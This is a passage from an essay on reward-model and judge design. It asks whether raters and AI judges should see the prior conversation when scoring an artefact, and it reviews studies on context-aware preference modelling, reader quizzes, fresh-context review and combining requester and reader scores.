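1. Collect conversations in which the requester corrected or changed a document, a summary or some code.
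2. Make two versions of each final artefact that differ only in whether they refer back to the conversation. Add some neutral words to the plain version, so that length doesn't explain the result.
3. Have the reward model score both versions after the full conversation, then again after a simple request such as "Write the sales section of this report."
4. Show the same pairs to people who have read the conversation and to people who have only the artefact.

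For the reward model, the main result would be:

effect of the conversation = (gap in scores after the conversation) − (gap in scores after the simple request)

Each gap is the score with the phrase minus the score without it. If the gaps were +0.5 and −0.2, the conversation would have added 0.7 to the phrase's value. If both were +0.5, the reward model would be scoring phrases of that kind higher regardless of the conversation.

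The test set should include cases where the history belongs in the text, such as a report that replaces an earlier one sent out with a wrong figure. Otherwise, developers might not notice if counterfactual training teaches the reward model to penalise every mention of an earlier version, including corrections and warnings that readers need.

If a developer then corrected the reward model, they would still have to train a policy with it to check whether the policy had replaced "not 14%" with other wording, such as "(corrected)", and whether it still gave useful warnings.

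## Who should judge an artefact, and what should they be shown?

To teach a reward model that "12%, not 14%" is a fault, a developer needs labels from somebody in the colleague's position. The developer could ask ordinary raters to imagine that position, test people who are actually in it, or use an AI judge in place of those people.

### Telling raters who will read the text

The easiest change is to add a sentence to the rater's screen: "A colleague who hasn't seen this conversation will read the report next week." Raters have to assume some reader anyway, and this sentence gives them all the same one. Developers already give their models similar instructions.

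Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, build this idea into the reward model. Their method first selects a context, such as who is asking or what the output is for, and then predicts which output is better in that context. A person can write the context, or a model can infer it from the prompt.

This splits the reward model's error into two parts. When there is one true context:

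total error ≤ prediction error + context error

The *prediction error* is how far the model's prediction is from the truth when it has the right context. The *context error* is how much its prediction changes when it has the wrong context instead.

In the earlier invented example, "not 14%" was worth −1.0 to a later reader. Suppose the reward model predicts −0.6 when its input lists the colleague as a reader, and +0.5 when it treats the manager as the only reader. In the second case the total error is 1.5, of which 0.4 is prediction error and 1.1 comes from the wrong context. Naming the colleague in the input would cut the error to 0.4. Training the model more on colleagues wouldn't help while it still treated the manager as the only reader, because it would still predict +0.5.

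Often nobody knows who will read a text, but the developer can average over the possible readers. If there is a 70% chance that the reader is new to the subject and values the phrase at −1.0, and a 30% chance that they know about the 14% and value it at +0.5, the average is 0.7 × (−1.0) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.55. At 50:50, the average is −0.25, which still favours the plain sentence. It becomes positive only if the chance of a new reader falls below one in three, so a rough guess may be good enough.

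#### Do reward models use the context?

To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better output depends on the context. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer that covers nutrition and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the one that covers sales is better for a student entering a business competition. Without the context, every model picked the better output about 50% of the time.

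The context was either a criterion or a scenario. A criterion states what the answer should do, such as use verified nutritional facts. A scenario describes the student's situation, and the model has to infer from it what the answer should do.

| Judge | Accuracy with a criterion | Accuracy with a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on these examples | 98.5% | 96.2% |
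| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People (100 examples of each) | 97% | 95% |

The untrained models did worse when given a scenario, such as "A colleague will read this next week", than when given a criterion, such as "Leave out figures that the requester has replaced". But a developer can write such a criterion only after noticing the fault. Training on examples closed most of the gap, though the test examples came from the same process as the training ones. On a dataset from another team, the same training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

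Models sometimes ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues told them to rate bad answers higher, then compared their choices with the votes of Chatbot Arena users. A model that followed the instruction should have disagreed with most votes. UltraRM, an open reward model, still agreed with 71.9% of them, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo did better, agreeing with 39.3%. A developer could therefore tell a reward model that the reader is a stranger and get nearly the same scores as before.

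Guessing the context was another weak point. When GPT-4 inferred a context from the prompt and the two answers, the trained Mistral model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 was also told which answer had won, but a developer wouldn't know that in practice.

More context isn't always better either. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reward models and AI judges a profile of a user's values and preferred style, with about 200 statements on values alone. The best models chose the right answer less than 75% of the time with the full profile, but more than 99% of the time with only the relevant parts. The 99% figure is partly a result of the method, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly from the relevant parts. The drop still suggests that a short description of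 the reader is safer than a long one. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar weakness in reward models that receive a user's past choices in the prompt, and proposes extra training at the time of use.

The examples from Pitis and colleagues include no earlier conversation. A reward model scoring the manager's report would be given the conversation and the note about the colleague together, and would have to discount some of that information. That could easily be harder than choosing between two essays about pizza.

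#### Do people change their verdicts?

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested both human and AI judges in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They took queries whose answers are hard to judge without more context, such as "Is coffee good for you?", and added follow-up questions with answers, such as whether the person has high blood pressure. Some follow-ups concerned the intended audience, for example whether the text was for experts or the general public.

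The judges compared answers from pairs of AI models under three conditions: nobody had the context, only the judges had it, or both the judges and the models had it. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won, excluding ties.

| Models compared | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
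| | AI | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | AI | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | AI | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

Malaviya and colleagues emphasise that context can reverse which model wins. The first two conditions are the relevant comparison for a rater judging an existing document, because the answers stayed the same and only the judges' information changed. Between those conditions, the AI judges changed their overall winner in all three match-ups, once from a near tie. The human raters kept the same winner in all three and changed it only when the models had written new answers. Each condition had at most 100 comparisons, so the study could have missed a modest effect on people.

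Human raters also agreed with each other 3 to 5 percentage points more when they had the context, but those increases weren't significant when only the judges had it. Agreement without context was 66–71%, which is very low on this measure. A two-to-one vote counts as about 67%, and three people choosing at random would score between about 63% and 75%, depending on how often they called a tie.

Context seemed to change what judges paid attention to. The share of written reasons that concerned style, length and other surface features fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. But human raters who received the context also had to check both answers against each follow-up question before choosing, and this checking may have contributed as much to the change as the context did.

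A developer could give raters a checklist for artefacts, with questions such as "Does the text mention anything this reader couldn't know about?" This would add a little time to each rating. The likely problem is that raters would still remember the conversation, even while trying to read as a stranger would. The early summarisation project avoided this by having raters read the summary before they saw the source.

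### Testing readers instead of asking them

A quiz doesn't require anyone to imagine being a stranger. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, use one to measure how much people learn from science news:

1. A language model writes six questions from the abstract of a scientific paper, and people check them. Two are true-or-false questions, two are multiple-choice questions about stated facts, and two require an inference. Every question has an "I do not know" option.
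2. A reader answers the questions from background knowledge.
3. The reader reads an article about the paper and can't return to it afterwards.
4. The reader answers the same questions again.

The raw gain is the share of right answers after reading minus the share before. The normalised gain divides this by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

For example, a reader who goes from 40% to 85% has a raw gain of 45 points and a normalised gain of 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

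In the first study, 30 science and engineering undergraduates read about 30 topics. News articles produced an average gain of 58.6 points, abstracts 54.0 and posts on X 26.7. The difference between articles and abstracts wasn't significant.

However, an article took 168 seconds to read on average, compared with 92 for an abstract and 36 for a post. Readers therefore gained about 21 points per minute from articles, 35 from abstracts and 44 from posts. Few people would conclude that the posts were the best texts, but the quiz score leaves out reading time, which matters to a busy colleague.

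#### Simulated readers

Human readers are expensive, so Soós and colleagues built a simulated one from a language model. Simply having the model answer the questions worked badly because it got 91.6% right, compared with 35.2% for people in the calibration data, and never chose "I do not know". Giving it the persona of a student made almost no difference.

Other changes brought the simulated reader closer to human readers. It had to write a short memory of the text and answer from that alone, and it could choose "I do not know". It also stated a probability for each answer before the software drew one at random. With all of these changes, it got 39.1% right and chose "I do not know" 30.4% of the time, compared with 24.1% for people.

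Matching these totals is easier than predicting which texts will teach people something. For individual topics, simulated and human gains were only weakly correlated. Soós and colleagues therefore use the simulator to filter many drafts, and say that it shouldn't replace tests with people. The simulator, like the simulated outcomes in the shopping experiment, would be most harmful if its mistakes favoured one kind of text.

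#### Using the score to improve articles

The researchers next had a model write several news articles for each abstract. They kept the articles with a positive simulated gain and used them to train a small Qwen model. Human readers then compared the trained model's articles with those of an agentic news generator based on the same Qwen model, over 20 topics and 640 readings.

| Measure | Agentic generator | Model trained on filtered articles | p-value of the difference |
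|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers before reading | 41.0% | 42.4% | Not given |
| Right answers after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% | 0.032 |
| Raw gain | 0.446 | 0.457 | 0.695 |
| Normalised gain | 0.719 | 0.777 | 0.048 |

The improvement was small, and more than half of the 2.6-point advantage after reading existed before anyone had read an article. The normalised gain is better evidence because it accounts for the starting point, and a second statistical model gave it a lower p-value of 0.015. But only simulated readers, not human ones, compared the new model with one trained on unfiltered articles, so the filter may not be what caused the improvement.

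Participants who had the abstract in front of them preferred the new model's article in 87% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a gap of 1.9 between the two scores, which is very large compared with the raw difference in learning of about one percentage point. The 87% therefore doesn't measure how much more people learned. The raters may still have been right, since accuracy accounted for 62% of the reasons they gave and a six-question quiz can miss an inaccurate sentence.

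#### What a quiz score leaves out

The obvious quiz question for the manager's colleague is "How much did sales grow?" She would answer correctly whether she had read "12%" or "12%, not 14%", so both versions would get full marks. The second version is worse because it makes her wonder whether somebody published a figure of 14%. A quiz could detect this only with a question such as "Does another report give a different figure?", to which the right answer is "I do not know".

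A good question about the docstring that began "All 8 steps run end-to-end" would be "Can you run only some of the steps?" It is based on what the reader needs to do, whereas questions based on the artefact or the conversation would mostly cover what the writer had already thought of.

Training on quiz scores could also produce oversimplified text. Soós and colleagues warn that optimising for knowledge gain might sacrifice nuance and scientific caution. A flat statement that a drug works is easier to remember than an accurate account of a small trial.

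Quizzing readers is expensive, so it is more realistic for checking a reward model than for producing all its training data. Participants in the study of generated articles received $120 for about six hours, or about $6 per article if each of them covered all 20 topics. Each version in a preference pair also needs its own readers, because someone who has read one already knows the answers for the other. At $6 per article, testing 10,000 pairs with one reader per version would cost $120,000, before paying anyone to write questions. Testing 300 pairs with five readers per version would cost $18,000.

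### What AI judges see

An AI judge is much cheaper than a human rater. It also has an advantage over any human who has read the conversation, because the developer can run it again without the conversation and nothing will carry over from the first run.

Published prompts suggest that researchers often show the judge the conversation as well as the response. The judge in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) receives the user's intent and the chat history, and one of its criteria is whether the response is "easy for the user to understand". *Drift No More?* (2025) supplies the user's goal and profile, the full history and a reference answer. *RankJudge* (2026) has judges compare two whole conversations and find the one bad reply. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives the judge only the user's question and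 two answers, but the judge still has to choose the answer that better follows the user's instructions.

These criteria either adopt the user's point of view or, in *RankJudge*, concern overall quality. That fits the suggestion in *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* that judges overlook missing background because they have already read it. But this is a small sample of four prompts that researchers wrote for evaluation, and companies may use different prompts in training.

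#### Judging a random fragment

The judge proposed under the articulacy post would be shown random fragments, which is meant to make models write text that makes sense locally. A judge who saw the sentence about sales without the conversation might at least ask where the 14% came from.

Showing judges random fragments would probably cause a new problem. A report can define a term on page one and use it on page five, and a judge who sees only page five would mark it down for leaving the term unexplained. A model trained on these judgments might explain every term in every paragraph. A colleague reading the report has all of it, so the natural choice is to show the judge the complete artefact without the conversation that preceded it. If an agent writes a final message to a user who was away, the judge would see only that message. Random fragments make more sense for reference material that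 people open in the middle, such as a long manual.

#### Reviewers in a new session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested something close to this. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artefacts, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, one of which was likely to mislead a reader. The same model then reviewed them with different amounts of background. F1 in the table combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its reported problems that were real.

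| What the reviewer saw | F1 | Misleading passages found |
|---|---|---|
| The artefact only, in a new session | 28.6% | 19% |
| The whole original session | 27.1% | 18% |
| The artefact and the original request, in a new session | 23.8% | 14% |
| The whole session and a first review | 21.7% | 12% |

Review in a new session was significantly better than a second review in the old one (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review in the old one (p = 0.26), and it found almost the same share of misleading passages. In the first version of the paper, Song claimed an advantage over all three alternatives, but withdrew most of that claim after finding that the advantage came from one of three runs and that the records of another run couldn't be verified.

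The study is also a poor test of phrases like "not 14%". Song planted the errors, so nothing in the original session would have made them look reasonable, whereas the manager's complaint explains the 14%. Reviewers in the original session also wrote in Korean while those in a new session wrote in English, which complicates the comparison.

Anthropic gives firmer advice in its guide to Fable 5, though without figures: "Separate, fresh-context verifier subagents tend to outperform self-critique." It suggests instructing these subagents to check the work "against the specification", so they see a statement of what the work is supposed to do but not the history of the session.

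#### Which model should judge?

A model keeps its own preferences in a new session. Song cites a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that language models rate their own outputs higher than comparable text from other sources. If a model tends to write "All 8 steps run end-to-end", it may not recognise that phrasing as odd when it judges the text. For this reason, Malaviya and colleagues did not let a model judge match-ups it had taken part in.

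A judge from another model family may help. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that models reviewing their own answers caught the most errors but did not significantly improve accuracy, partly because they also rejected 35% of the correct answers. They needed 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from a different family. The experiment tested whether answers were correct, so it is only indirect evidence about clarity.

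A weaker model may be a poor judge of clarity, because a text it can follow isn't necessarily clear to a person. Another commenter on the articulacy post objects to having Fable explain things to Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, because a weak model misunderstands in different ways from a person who lacks context. The colleague is an intelligent person who is missing one piece of information. A small model might lose track of a long argument that the colleague would follow easily, then accept "not 14%" without wondering about it.

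The commenter offers no data, but the objection is reasonable, and it gets some support from Soós and colleagues, who had trouble making a model answer like a student. A capable judge with less information is probably a better substitute for the colleague than a weak judge with all of it. Whichever judge a developer uses, they should compare some of its verdicts with those of real readers.

### Why hiding the conversation isn't enough

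Suppose the assistant had overlooked the manager's correction and left "Sales grew by 14%" in the report. A judge who saw only the report would have no reason to object to this short, clear sentence. Another comment on the articulacy post makes the general point that a rubric for clear writing can't distinguish true statements from false ones when both are clear.

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) measured a similar effect in *Context Does Matter*. Crowdworkers judged replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Workers who hadn't seen the earlier conversation rated more of the replies as relevant than those who had. Siro and colleagues think this was because these workers had no evidence against the replies. For example, a horror film recommendation seems relevant to someone who doesn't know that the viewer asked for a comedy.

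The workers also agreed with each other less about relevance when they couldn't see the earlier conversation, with a kappa of 0.53 compared with 0.70 when they saw all of it. Usefulness ratings depended even more on what workers saw. Labels from workers who saw none of the earlier conversation matched those from workers who saw all of it only 15% of the time.

Raters didn't need to read everything, though. When Siro and colleagues showed them only the message in which the viewer first said what they wanted, agreement on relevance (kappa) rose to 0.75. GPT-4 summaries raised it less, to 0.60. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the ratings were right, because the researchers had no ratings from the original viewers to compare them with. Showing only that first message also suited this dataset, where people rarely changed their minds.

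The manager did change something, so a rater shown only the first request would expect a sales report but wouldn't know that the growth figure should be 12%. A better summary for checking the request would list the final requirements, including "the growth figure is 12%". It wouldn't need to mention the 14%.

### Two scores for one sentence

A judge who knows the request and a judge who doesn't can each catch mistakes that the other is likely to miss, so a developer could collect a score from each. The first would see the final requirements or the whole conversation, and score whether the artefact does what the requester asked. The second would see only the artefact and a short description of its reader, and score whether that reader could understand and use it.

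Here are some invented scores out of 10:

| Version | Requester's side | Later reader's side |
|---|---|---|
| "Sales grew by 14%" | 0 | 9 |
| "Sales grew by 12%, not 14%" | 9 | 5 |
| "Sales grew by 12%" | 8 | 9 |

The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average, where w is the weight on the requester's side:

combined score = w × requester's score + (1 − w) × later reader's score

If w is 1, "12%, not 14%" wins by 9 to 8, as it does in ordinary ratings from inside the conversation. If w is 0, the false sentence ties with the plain true one at 9. The plain true sentence wins for every weight between 0 and 0.8. The exact weight hardly matters here, because that sentence scores well with readers both inside and outside the conversation.

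Preference pairs don't always include such a version. If the policy produced only the first two sentences and w were 0.3, the false one would score 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. The true but clumsy one would score 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.2. The developer would be training the policy to leave errors in, because a high clarity score can offset an error in a weighted average.

Treating the requirements as a pass-or-fail check avoids this. Any version that fails loses to any version that passes, and the later reader's score decides between versions that pass. The false sentence loses to both of the others, and "Sales grew by 12%" beats "12%, not 14%" by 9 to 5. The check has to be accurate, because one that only looked for the characters "12%" would also pass "Sales fell by 12%".

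A developer can't make this check by setting a minimum score on an ordinary reward model, because those scores have no fixed zero point. The check needs yes/no labels, like the ones InstructGPT's raters gave before they ranked outputs. The weighted average has a related problem, because separately trained reward models may use different scales. Doubling one model's scores doubles its influence, whatever w the developer chose.

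#### Choosing the weights

The right balance depends on what the text is for. A chat reply that nobody will keep has no later reader, so the requester's score is enough. The person who asked for a docstring may read it once, while other programmers rely on it for years, so their judgement should get most of the weight once the docstring is accurate.

Weighting judgements by the number of readers can mislead. Fifty colleagues might receive the report, but the manager is responsible for it and may have reasons they don't know about. If the manager wants the old figure kept so that the board can see the change, the requirements should include it, and a version without that figure should fail the check. Later readers can show whether the report makes sense to them, but the manager decides what it is supposed to say.

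A mistaken description of the reader could matter more than a slightly wrong weight. If the colleagues had already received a draft with the 14% in it, they might give "12%, not 14%" a 9 and the plain sentence a 5. The sentence with the correction would then be better under either the pass-or-fail check or an equal weighting.

Collecting two judgements roughly doubles the work for each pair, but most pairs don't need both. A developer could start with artefacts that a model revised after a correction, because the manager and the colleague are most likely to disagree about those.
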